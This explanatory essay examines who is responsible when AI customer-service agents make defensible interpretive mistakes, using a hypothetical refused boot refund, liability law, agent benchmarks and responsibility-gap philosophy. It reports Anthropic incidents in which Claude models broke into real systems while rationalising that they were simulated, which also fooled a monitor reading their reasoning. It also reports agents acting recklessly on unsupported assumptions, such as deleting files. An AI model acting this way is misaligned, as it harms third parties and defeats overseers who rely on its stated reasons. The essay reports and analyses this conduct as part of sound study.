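# Responsibility for defensible mistakes by AI agents in business

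## What it means for an AI agent to misjudge, and who is involved

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions, such as making payments, sending messages and changing databases, with little step-by-step human direction. Businesses use agents to answer customers, process refunds, recommend products and run marketing campaigns. Most of this work follows written rules, but where the rules leave gaps, the agent has to choose an interpretation and act on it. That interpretation can be reasonable and still be wrong. Someone then loses money, and it may be unclear whether the business that used the agent, the company that built it or nobody has to cover the loss.

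Businesses have adopted AI agents quickly, although the figures are uncertain. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, cite figures from the consultancy KPMG that put the share of organisations with deployed agents at about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. They also find no agreed definition of an agent in the literature, so part of the increase may come from companies relabelling software they already had. Business agents were already handling refunds by March 2026, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) wrote in *Agentic AI and consumers* that most worked within narrow limits and often handed cases to staff.

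### A refused refund

In a hypothetical case, a customer buys boots online for 180 euros, tries them on in her living room, finds that they pinch and asks for her money back. The boots are not faulty and the legal period for changing her mind has passed, so she relies on the shop's longer returns policy, which promises a refund for "unused" items but does not define the word. The AI agent in charge of the shop's returns reads in her message that she walked up and down in the boots, decides that they are therefore not "unused", refuses the refund and closes the case. Months later, a consumer tribunal decides that the boots did count as unused and that the shop owed her the refund.

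The refund example in the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) relies on the same distinction between customers' statutory rights and extras that a shop adds in its own terms, such as an extended returns period. A shop cannot shrink a statutory right by reading it narrowly. In this case, however, the word "unused" comes from the shop's own terms, and the shop did not define it.

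An interpretive judgement is a choice between two or more readings of a rule, instruction or situation when the text does not settle which is right. Both readings are reasonable here. Walking in boots is using them, and the shop cannot tell from a message whether the customer stayed on the carpet. But nobody can find out whether boots fit without putting them on, and people in high-street shops do that before they pay. A competent returns clerk could have chosen either reading. The refusal is therefore a defensible mistake, which is an action that a competent person could have taken on the same information but that turns out to be wrong. The agent also had the option of escalation, which means handing a decision to a human instead of acting on it.

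A chatbot could also have misread the policy, but as Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law*, a system that only produces text does damage through a person who interprets the text and acts on it. If a chatbot had told a clerk that the boots looked used, the clerk would still have had to refuse the refund, and might have decided not to. An agent acts on its reading of the word without waiting for a clerk. It updates the shop's records, withholds the 180-euro refund and has the boots posted back.

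How much room an agent has to misjudge depends on two separate settings. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, calls them action-space and autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which its tools and permissions determine. Autonomy is how far it can decide for itself what to do, which depends on its instructions and how closely people supervise it. The returns agent has a small action-space, since it can only pay or refuse modest sums and write to customers. It has a lot of autonomy, because the shop told it to apply the policy using its own judgement. If the shop had given it a page of definitions instead, it would have had less room to misread the policy.

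### Malfunction, fabrication and misjudgement

Agents go wrong in other ways as well, and the differences decide what anyone can do about it afterwards.

A system malfunctions when it fails to do what it was specified to do. For example, the agent might approve the refund but pay out 18 euros because it passed the wrong figure to the payment tool. IMDA lists errors of this sort, including calling the right tool with the wrong input and booking an appointment on the wrong date. Anyone can check the payment against the order, and an engineer can look for the cause.

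Fabrication is the invention of a fact or a rule. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, began losing their login sessions when they switched devices. Customers cancelled their subscriptions after "Sam" from customer support wrote that this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. Fortune reported that Sam was a bot and that there was no new policy.

A misjudgement is a wrong choice where the specification left room for choice, as with the boots. It need not be defensible. In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic found that Claudius had for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, which is fabrication. It had also quoted prices for metal cubes without any research and sold them at a loss. Setting prices was its job, so the low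 prices were not a malfunction, but no competent shopkeeper quotes a price without looking up the cost. Newer models and tools later made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, although legal hurdles and manipulation by humans still caused trouble. Better models should eliminate many careless misjudgements like the cube prices, but a more capable agent would still have faced the same undefined word in the boots case.

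A rough test for telling the three apart is whether the right answer existed anywhere when the agent acted. For the 18 euros, it was in the order record. For Cursor's login policy, a search of the company's actual policies would have shown that there was no such rule. For "unused", there was no answer to look up until the tribunal gave one. The test is less clear in borderline cases. If the agent had written to the customer that "our policy excludes worn footwear", it would have presented its own interpretation as a rule, and the misjudgement would have been partly a fabrication.

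It is normal to leave an agent some room for choice. Riedl and Desai give the example of someone who asks an assistant to spend up to $100 to have a document delivered by ten the next morning. The assistant finds a courier for $95 and the postal service for $75. Choosing the courier because the post has been unreliable is a reasonable use of that discretion, but spending $150 would exceed the assistant's authority. The refusal of the boots resembles the choice of the $95 courier, because the agent had permission to decide the case and nobody could have shown at the time that it was wrong.

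### Why this kind of error looks human

Alasdair Mangham, an executive at the governance software company Convene who has worked in technology since 1994, distinguishes misjudgements from malfunctions. In his essay *To Err is Human. What is it to be AI?*, he argues that computers spent sixty years teaching people to expect correct answers, and that AI agents can now be "wrong in the way that humans are wrong". A malfunction, he writes, is an engineering failure that someone can isolate and repair. A misjudgement may be reasonable, even defensible, given the available information and still be wrong.

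People are used to dealing with human misjudgement. A court hearing a negligence claim against a professional looks at whether the professional went about the decision properly, and many claims fail because a sensible peer might have reached the same wrong conclusion. Employers also plan for error. Mangham recalls benefits offices where managers typically had to keep material mistakes to no more than 5% of assessments. When one clerk raised the team's error rate, the manager retrained the clerk, checked their work more closely and, if nothing improved, moved them off assessments. Customers know to ask for a supervisor. Anthropic likewise graded its AI shopkeeper against what one would expect of a human manager.

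Mangham's central claim is that neither the routines for human error nor those for software faults fully fit an agent's misjudgement. His point about software faults is persuasive, because an engineer who investigates the boots case will find nothing broken. The shop bought the agent because it can apply a loosely worded policy to a situation nobody wrote down, and Mangham argues that the same flexibility makes some error unavoidable.

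On the human side, Mangham's best argument is about scale. If a hundred professionals each get 2% of cases wrong, their mistakes mostly differ, and colleagues catch some of them. An AI system with the same error rate may repeat one mistake wherever the same clause comes up. In the shop, a team of clerks would probably have disagreed about what "unused" meant, and a manager could have seen from this that the policy needed a definition. An agent that always reads the word strictly gives no such signal, and if a thousand customers send back boots they tried on indoors, the shop wrongly keeps 180,000 euros. This argument depends on the agent being consistent, which is an empirical question. Elsewhere in the essay, Mangham writes that a multi-step AI system can give materially different results from the same inputs.

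He is less convincing on correction. He says that nobody can take an AI aside for a quiet word, and that changes to its instructions are expensive, disruptive and liable to cause new problems. That may be true of a large system with many connected parts. But in the case of the boots, the shop can add and test one sentence stating that trying footwear on indoors does not count as use, which would then apply to every later customer. The CMA expects roughly this when it tells businesses to refine prompts and workflows quickly once a problem appears. The new sentence would not settle what other undefined words mean or help the customers the agent has already refused.

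### Who controls what

Several parties contributed to the refusal. The developer is the company that makes the underlying model or the agent product. When two companies split that work, it helps to distinguish the model developer from the agent builder. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own operations, and the user is the person who gives the agent its task.

| Party | In the boots case | What it controls |
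|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company whose language model runs inside the agent | The model's training, and with it the model's general habits in reading instructions; the release of new versions |
| Agent builder | The software firm that sells the returns agent | The tools, the built-in instructions, the logs, and whether the product has a route for passing doubtful cases to staff |
| Deployer | The shop | The wording of the returns policy, the agent's permissions, the threshold for escalation, and how often staff check decisions |
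| User | The returns manager who sets the agent to work | The daily instructions, and the handling of any cases the agent passes on |
| Harmed person | The customer | What she writes in her message, and whether she complains |

Real supply chains are more complicated. IMDA adds platform providers and tooling providers, and notes that one organisation can fill several roles, as when a shop builds its own agent. Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a list from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology, also includes data providers and hosts. The user can also be the person who loses money, as in an example that Riedl and Desai discuss, in which a consumer sent a shopping bot for eggs and it bought a dozen for 31.43 dollars.

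Knowledge, like control, is divided among the parties. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no single actor in an AI supply chain sees the whole of it. The model developer has never read the shop's returns policy, for example, and the shop cannot inspect the model. This strengthens Mangham's complaint that each party can point to another, because their defences could all be true at once. The model developer can say that it sells a general-purpose model and knows nothing about boots. The builder can say that its product could pass doubtful cases to staff and that the shop set the threshold for doing so. The shop can answer that it paid for software advertised as able to handle returns, and the returns manager can say that she used what the shop gave her.

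### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, and it depends on what people knew and could have done differently. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is morally responsible when everybody acted sensibly.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it if necessary and accept the consequences. A person can have that duty without deserving blame. For example, a complaints manager has to answer for a refusal they had no part in. IMDA places accountability on the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them.

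Legal liability is an obligation that a court or tribunal can enforce, usually by ordering someone to pay. A business can be liable even when nobody would call it blameworthy, and a person who behaved badly may avoid liability for lack of proof.

Fault-based liability requires the claimant to show that someone's conduct fell short. The main example is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. That level of care is called the standard of care. According to Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), a claimant must establish a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and loss.

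Strict liability does not require proof of fault, and a contract debt works in much the same way. Once the tribunal has decided that "unused" covers the boots, the shop owes the customer 180 euros, however carefully it chose and tested its agent, and even though the agent's reading was defensible. That defensibility could matter a good deal in a negligence claim, or in a dispute between the shop and the builder over who bears the cost.

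Two legal concepts describe how a person might be liable for an agent's acts. In agency law, a principal is a person bound by what another does on their behalf, within the authority given. Riedl and Desai warn against treating software as a human agent, even though the shop looks like a principal, because a human agent agreed to the role and can be made to pay for exceeding it. Vicarious liability is one person's liability, typically an employer's, for a wrong committed by another. The law firm HSF Kramer, summarising the Taskforce's draft statement of January 2026, explains that this does not cover an AI's own acts because an AI is not a legal person whose wrong the employer could answer for.

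Mangham concludes that current law provides no clear answer, and that nobody can hold a system negligent for doing what it was designed to do. The second point is true, but a court would consider whether the people involved took reasonable care, for instance whether the shop did so in letting an agent settle such cases alone. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) likewise argues that because an AI cannot be liable, responsibility has to fall on people or companies. According to the CMA, a British business dealing with customers is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent.

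SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the Taskforce, in its final statement of July 2026, found English law largely able to deal with AI harms without a special regime. The statement does not bind any court, and the Taskforce, whose job is to promote English law, was perhaps unlikely to find it inadequate. Still, Mangham's claim is too strong in the case of the boots, because the customer has a contract with the shop and the shop has to pay.

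His worry is better founded when the harmed person has no contract to rely on and has to prove that somebody was careless. If every party in the table took reasonable care, or if nobody can work out or prove which of them did not, there may be an accountability gap, meaning a harm for which no person can be held responsible.

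## How agents settle ambiguous rules and where they go wrong

A court deciding whether anyone was careless over the boots would want to know how the agent got from the word "unused" to a refusal. The agent runs on a language model, which takes the text of the returns policy, the customer's message and the order record as input and produces more text. The surrounding software turns some of that output into actions. The process has roughly five steps, although a real agent may merge some or go back and forth between them.

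### From a clause to an action

An agent first reads the rule to work out whether it settles the case, and often it does not. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for customer-service agents. Cao found 17 places where a competent employee could have justified more than one action. Some rules used a term the policy never defined, such as "unused". Other rules were clear individually but became ambiguous when combined. For example, passengers on the cheapest fare could not change their flights but could upgrade their cabin, and passengers in better cabins could change flights, so it was unclear whether someone on the cheapest fare could upgrade first and then change flights.

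The returns agent is also missing some facts, such as how long the customer walked around in the boots and whether the soles are marked. It can ask her, check its records or make an assumption. Asking about the soles might have changed the outcome, but agents tend to be weak at asking. In simulated complaints, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that agents did relatively well on delivery corrections and disputed charges, where the remedy was fairly obvious, and worse when they had to get missing information over several messages.

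Small differences in wording can then affect which reading the agent settles on. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether language models can report the ordinary meaning of words, which courts often need to establish. The models' answers changed with the phrasing of the question and matched native speakers' intuitions poorly. An agent might therefore give inconsistent answers to "Has the customer used the boots?" and "Are the boots still unused?" *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a more basic objection. It discusses Kevin Newsom, an American judge who consulted ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping", and argues that such a question assumes there is one correct answer.

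The fourth step is the tool call, which turns the reading into a refund or a refusal. Well-designed tools can stop a bad reading from having any effect. Cao found two ambiguities in the simulated shop's policy, but neither mattered, because the shop's software blocked further changes to an order once the agent had modified it. The airline's software did not check whether a passenger qualified for a cancellation or compensation, so those decisions depended on the agent's interpretation. Ambiguity affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks. The airline's rules were also more complicated, so Cao cannot say how much of the difference came from the tools. Tools would not have helped much in the boots case, because a payment tool can reject a refund that is larger than the order but cannot check whether someone has used the boots.

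Finally, the agent gives a reason for its decision. That reason is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the decision. People have the same problem. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites 1977 work by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose subjects gave plausible explanations for their choices that did not reflect how they had chosen. Agents' explanations seem to get worse when the rules make a task hard to finish. According to *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), agents in easy conditions explain themselves by citing the rules, but under this pressure they increasingly justify what they were going to do anyway.

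### DRIP-R: forty returns with no single right answer

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the boots case. The researchers started from Amazon's real returns policy, which accepts most products within 30 days in "original or unused condition" but does not define the phrase. A language model picked out ambiguous clauses, and two experts checked them. Another model wrote 500 return requests that depended on these clauses, and the researchers cut them down to 40. In one, a customer with a record of frequent returns wants to send back headphones she tested for two hours, a wall adapter she used once and a laptop cover still in its packaging.

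The researchers combined each request with 10 customer personas to make 400 scenarios. A language model played the customer. The agent could ask questions and look up the order. Each case ended in one of seven ways: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal, escalation to a human, or the customer giving up. Four models played the agent: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

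All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios and four different outcomes in 13.3%. Across all conversations, full refunds were the most common result at 34%, followed by refusals at 18% and escalations at 16%.

Agreement among all four models is a strict test, because there are seven possible outcomes and a gift card counts as different from a refund to the customer's bank. If each model had picked outcomes at random in the overall proportions, all four would have matched about 1.5% of the time, and any two about 20% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from the same company, matched in 21.1% of the scenarios where the researchers compared them, so one model's decision was almost no help in predicting the other's.

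The models also did not reliably reach the same outcome when a scenario was repeated. The researchers ran each model three times on 98 of the scenarios and counted how often two runs ended the same way.

| Model | Agreement between repeated runs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% |

Two features of the design probably push these figures down. The simulated customer varied between runs, so the agent was not always responding to the same conversation. More importantly, 35 of the 40 requests were selected after a model had answered them inconsistently in trial runs. DRIP-R therefore shows how agents behave on cases the researchers already knew to be unstable, not how often a shop's agent would waver on ordinary returns.

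Three annotators, who saw the policy but none of the models' answers, marked every outcome they found plausible for ten of the requests. Each request received between three and five plausible outcomes, and the annotators' selections matched exactly only about 10% of the time. Borkakoty and colleagues conclude that people diverged as strongly as the models. The comparison is loose, because the annotators listed acceptable outcomes while the models had to choose one, and nobody has yet tested customer-service staff on the same scenarios. The researchers published a direct comparison for three requests, and on two of them the models agreed with each other more than the annotators did. Still, the annotations are good evidence that many of the models' conflicting decisions were defensible.

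The agent's manner, which was not part of the policy, also changed the results. The researchers gave the agent one of five manners, ranging from "direct" to "very helpful". With all four models, direct agents refused the most requests and very helpful ones the fewest. This is partly by design, since the description of the very helpful manner allowed for bending small rules. But a shop that chooses a friendly or businesslike tone for its agent may not realise that the tone also affects how many refunds the agent refuses.

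The customer's personality had a smaller effect. Results favoured extraverted and neurotic customers slightly more, relative to the company, and agreeable customers slightly less. The strongest of these correlations was 0.11, which accounts for roughly 1% of the variation. Paying people more for being difficult would be unfair, but on this evidence the unfairness is small.

The agents also followed the policy better in conversation than in their decisions. A separate model graded both on a five-point scale, and the gap was largest, at 0.29 points, for clauses that combined several conditions. Amazon's policy, for example, requires items to be unused, with tags attached, seals intact and in the original packaging, but it is unclear whether a customer who fails one condition loses all or part of the refund. When the researchers gave the agents a version of the policy with the ambiguities resolved,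 adherence rose by 0.26 points. Clarifying the text worked better than adding a fixed rule to the agent's instructions, because the rule sometimes forced an outcome that contradicted the agent's reasoning.

All four models are now fairly old, and no DRIP-R results for newer ones appear to be available. The researchers ran a simpler follow-up with airline requests and rules derived from Ryanair's policies, again using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The two models chose different outcomes in 47 of 100 scenarios. Over three runs, GPT-4.1 changed its answer in 16 scenarios and GPT-5 in 46, although GPT-5's count fell to 23 once the researchers merged outcomes that meant nearly the same thing. GPT-5 is the newer model, so these results don't suggest that newer models are automatically more consistent.

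### Recognising ambiguity and acting anyway

An agent that recognised the problem with "unused" could say so before closing the case. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested whether models point out ambiguity in ordinary questions. They gave ten models 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models identified a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked whether each question was ambiguous. But when they were just asked the questions, they typically answered more than 95% of the time. The models that asked for clarification most often were from the Claude family, and they did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

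The gap is probably a little smaller than it looks, since many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, but that can't account for the whole difference between 60% and 5%. Su and Cardie suspect the cause is training that rewards answers human raters find helpful. They also found that models asked even fewer clarifying questions when they received background passages along with the question. A returns agent always has the policy and the order record as background. If the same effect applies there, giving the agent the documents it needs could make it less likely to ask about them.

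A model can word its answer cautiously and still settle on one interpretation. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked three models about ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. In 63 of 72 responses, the model settled on an interpretation or gave advice that presupposed one, often after a "maybe" or "possibly". The test was strict, and only one researcher coded the responses.

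These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier that only wrote text. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that operated a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It describes a tendency it calls blind goal-directedness, in which an agent pursues the user's goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. In one of the 90 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidied up a folder. The folder contained two scripts, and agents often guessed from the names and ran one that deleted every file. In another task, an agent filled in a tax form by assuming that the user was a citizen with a disability, because that lowered the tax.

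Across all the tasks, the agents showed blind goal-directedness 80.8% of the time. On the 30 tasks built around ambiguity, they set out to act on an unsupported assumption in 74.0% of runs and completed the action in 42.6%. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably provoked this behaviour, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often it occurs in everyday use. The gap between 74.0% and 42.6% is more informative, because smaller models looked safer mainly by failing to finish what they started. A more competent agent with the same habit would do more damage.

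Newer models do better, but the problem remains. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on office work with email, calendars and support tickets. Every model had instructions to ask a question instead of guessing if a request was ambiguous. One request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when she had sent two with that subject. On the 45 ambiguous tasks, the models acted without asking 38.8% of the time, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2.

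Models guessed in about 11% of cases when the ambiguous item stood alone, but in 76% when it was part of an email thread or a recurring series of meetings. The boots case is closer to the item that stands alone, since it concerns one order. But its ambiguity is harder to notice, because nothing in the shop's records shows that "unused" has a second meaning, whereas two emails with the same subject visibly conflict.

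In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as dates and technical terms from research questions and gave them to three research agents, which search the web and write long reports. One of the agents used GPT-5.4. Nobody had told the agents to ask, and most often they did not notice that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations stayed about as accurate as before, so the user received a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question from the one they had asked. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that how often an agent asks varied more with the software around the model than with the model itself.

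### Strict readers

Much of this resembles human error. A tired clerk also fills gaps with assumptions, avoids asking awkward questions and comes up with a justification afterwards. But models seem to apply rules more literally than experienced people do. *Judge AI* (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment previously run on US federal judges and law students. The judges tended to favour sympathetic defendants, though sympathy was legally irrelevant, and gave precedent less weight than the law required. Sympathy did not affect the models' decisions, which were more like the students'. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that rewriting the prompts did not make GPT decide like the judges.

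Judges are supposed to ignore sympathy, but a shop clerk who feels sorry for a customer and reads "unused" generously may be closer to what the shop intended by its policy. The agent has only the wording to go on, and "I walked up and down in them" sounds a lot like use. But DRIP-R suggests that this strictness has limits. Its agents gave nearly twice as many full refunds as refusals, and the customer's personality had a small influence.

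### Ten thousand decisions

Mangham's worry about repeated mistakes is more serious. Suppose a retailer's agent decides 10,000 returns and is wrong 2% of the time on average. The expected number of errors is 200 whether or not the errors are related, but a relationship between them changes how far the actual number is likely to be from 200.

If the errors are independent, each decision has a variance of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Over 10,000 decisions the variances add up to 196, so the standard deviation is √196 = 14. The number of errors will almost always be between 160 and 240. If every return is worth 180 euros, the retailer can expect wrong refusals worth about 36,000 euros and set the money aside.

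Now suppose the agent applies a single reading to every case, and there is a 2% chance that the reading is wrong. The agent then makes either no errors or 10,000. The average is still 200, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √0.0196 = 1,400, a hundred times larger. If the reading is wrong, the retailer wrongly keeps 1.8 million euros.

Real agents will be somewhere in between. If *n* is the number of decisions, *p* the error rate and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two decisions, then the variance of the total is

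*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

This gives the first answer when *ρ* is 0 and the second when *ρ* is 1. A correlation of only 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a sample of cases, raises the standard deviation from 14 to about 141. With enough decisions, even slightly correlated errors can produce very bad totals.

Mangham's own example differs slightly because the system misreads only one clause. If that clause comes up in 2% of returns, the agent makes about 200 errors, and the total varies no more than it would with independent errors. The retailer's overall error rate looks normal, but all the mistakes affect the same kind of customer for the same reason. An audit would have to sort decisions by clause to find them, because a count of errors wouldn't show the pattern.

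In DRIP-R, GPT-5 reached the same outcome in only about a third of repeated runs, so it would not have repeated a misreading with every customer. Cao's airline tests found more consistency on a clause that allowed compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The clause left unclear whether the change or cancellation was a condition for compensation, and the benchmark's answer key assumed that it was not. GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, from three different companies, each tried one task involving this clause four times. None of the 12 attempts matched the key, and on a second such task only one did. The models consistently took the stricter reading, that compensation required a change or cancellation. They split on other ambiguous clauses, so consistency seems to depend heavily on the wording.

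Task length also affects how consistently agents go wrong. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into bias, which stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance, which changes. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when the models reasoned for longer and took more actions. The tasks in the study had correct answers, which the boots case did not have at the time. But if the pattern holds, a quick decision about one word is more likely to go wrong in the same way each time than a long negotiation over three products. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that repeated runs became more consistent when the researchers spelled out what counted as success, so ambiguous instructions cause some of the variation.

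Most direct measurements of correlated error come from forecasting. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of agents running on the same model, which made ten such agents about as useful as 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

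Using these numbers directly in the returns calculation would be a mistake. Everyone tends to miss the same surprising events, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the analyst expected given the difficulty of the questions. Predicting an event also differs from interpreting a policy, where DRIP-R found far less agreement.

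Mangham is therefore right to worry about scale, but he overstates how uniform the errors are. Losses can add up even when an agent's decisions vary. If it reads "unused" strictly in 70% of cases, about 700 of every thousand customers who tried on their boots indoors will be refused a refund. That is better for the customers as a group than a thousand refusals, and a manager who compares cases may notice that the policy is unclear. But the shop can't explain why two people who did the same thing got different answers.

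The formula also applies to human teams, whose members are not fully independent either. Clerks learn from the same manual and the same manager, and Mangham mentions the groupthink in financial institutions before 2008. He argues that human errors of this kind build up slowly and that someone may object along the way, whereas an agent can apply a bad reading of a rule to every customer from its first day.

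### Reasons that cannot be taken at face value

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models regularly wrote in their reasoning that everything around them was simulated. By that account, the mistake looks almost defensible, since the people running the test had said it was a simulation and the models believed them.

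In its September assessment, Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation. It concluded that the models had disregarded or misread considerable evidence that the systems were real, in ways that favoured carrying on with the task. It called this biased reasoning and also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. In the most serious case, the investigators showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise that it came from a real system. The investigators also reran the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model mostly continued until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said about them.

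Breaking into a computer system is very different from refusing a refund, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Its newer models showed less biased reasoning, although it found no definite root cause. The difficulty with evidence still applies to ordinary business decisions. The models' mistake was not defensible, because a competent person with the same information would have stopped to check. Anyone who read only the models' stated reasons could have missed that. One of Anthropic's own automated monitors missed it in the most serious case, where it read the reasoning and accepted that the environment was simulated.

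The returns agent's explanation, that the customer had walked up and down in the boots, has the same weakness as evidence. It would be equally plausible whether the agent had considered both meanings of "unused" or had never noticed the second. To find out, the shop would have to rerun the case with different details, such as a customer who says she only stood up in the boots, and see whether the answer changes.

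## Who gets blamed when everyone acted reasonably

A customer who loses a refund usually wants to know whose fault it was. It makes little sense to blame the AI returns agent, because nobody can punish it and it can't reliably explain its own reasons. Philosophers have argued since 2004 about whether that leaves anyone to blame. More recently, researchers have tested whom people blame in practice and found that they place some of the blame on people who had little control over the outcome.

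### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, this principle is enough to divide responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down their own house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

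Machines that learn don't fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the flow of people through an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift has no defect, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and he calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the gap.

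Unlike the lift, the returns agent typically does not change itself after the sale, because its language model stays the same until someone installs a new version. But part of the argument still applies, because a neural network does not store what it has learned as rules that people can read. Its makers have to test it to find out how it behaves, and they are unlikely to have tested it on boots worn across a living room. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents, noting that users, developers and deployers all lack full control over what an agent does. It also mentions the "many hands" problem from business ethics, in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual is clearly responsible.

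Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that bureaucracies and corporations had the problem of many hands long before AI. They also think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed because nobody intended, foresaw or controlled the harm. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain to each other why something happened, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient what a diagnostic system based its answer on. A public accountability gap is the same failure in a public body, which owes citizens an explanation. An active responsibility gap exists before anything goes wrong, when the people who build or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it.

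The public gap does not arise in the boots case, because the shop is a private business, but it would if a benefits office used a similar agent. There may well have been an active responsibility gap, since the shop could have assumed that the software firm had thought about undefined words, while the firm assumed that the shop would define them.

For defensible mistakes, AI worsens the moral accountability gap, not the culpability gap. If a clerk had refused the refund, her refusal would also have been a defensible mistake, and most people would not blame her for it. So the agent did not create the absence of blame. But when the shop replaced the clerk, it lost a person who could say what she had been thinking when she read the word "unused". The returns manager can only pass on an explanation that the agent generated.

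### The person nearest the machine

Matthias worries that nobody will take the blame, but in *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries that it will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

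One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. But the control room did not directly display the level of cooling water in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the public story left out the designers, managers and regulators who had made those mistakes likely.

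The returns manager is in a similar position. If the shop tells the tribunal that a human oversees all returns, it means her, even though the agent never passed this case on to her, so she had no chance to stop the refusal.

### The decision to deploy

A common reply to Matthias is that somebody at the shop chose to hand refunds to a system whose individual decisions nobody could predict, and that person had full control over that choice. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without warning about the dangers, but he treats this as a separate issue.

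*The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) argues that there are no responsibility gaps. On this view, some harms are blameless. For the others, the designers, manufacturers or regulators behind the machine are indirectly to blame, because they should have made sure that its level of risk was morally acceptable.

The disagreement is largely about what a person has to foresee to be responsible. Matthias thinks they must foresee the particular error. He dismisses statistics as useless for deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out a mistake. This standard seems too demanding. A restaurant owner who leaves fish out of the fridge cannot know which diner will fall ill, but is still to blame when one does. Similarly, although the shop could not have predicted this refusal, it could easily have predicted that customers would try on boots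 at home and that the word "unused" would cause arguments.

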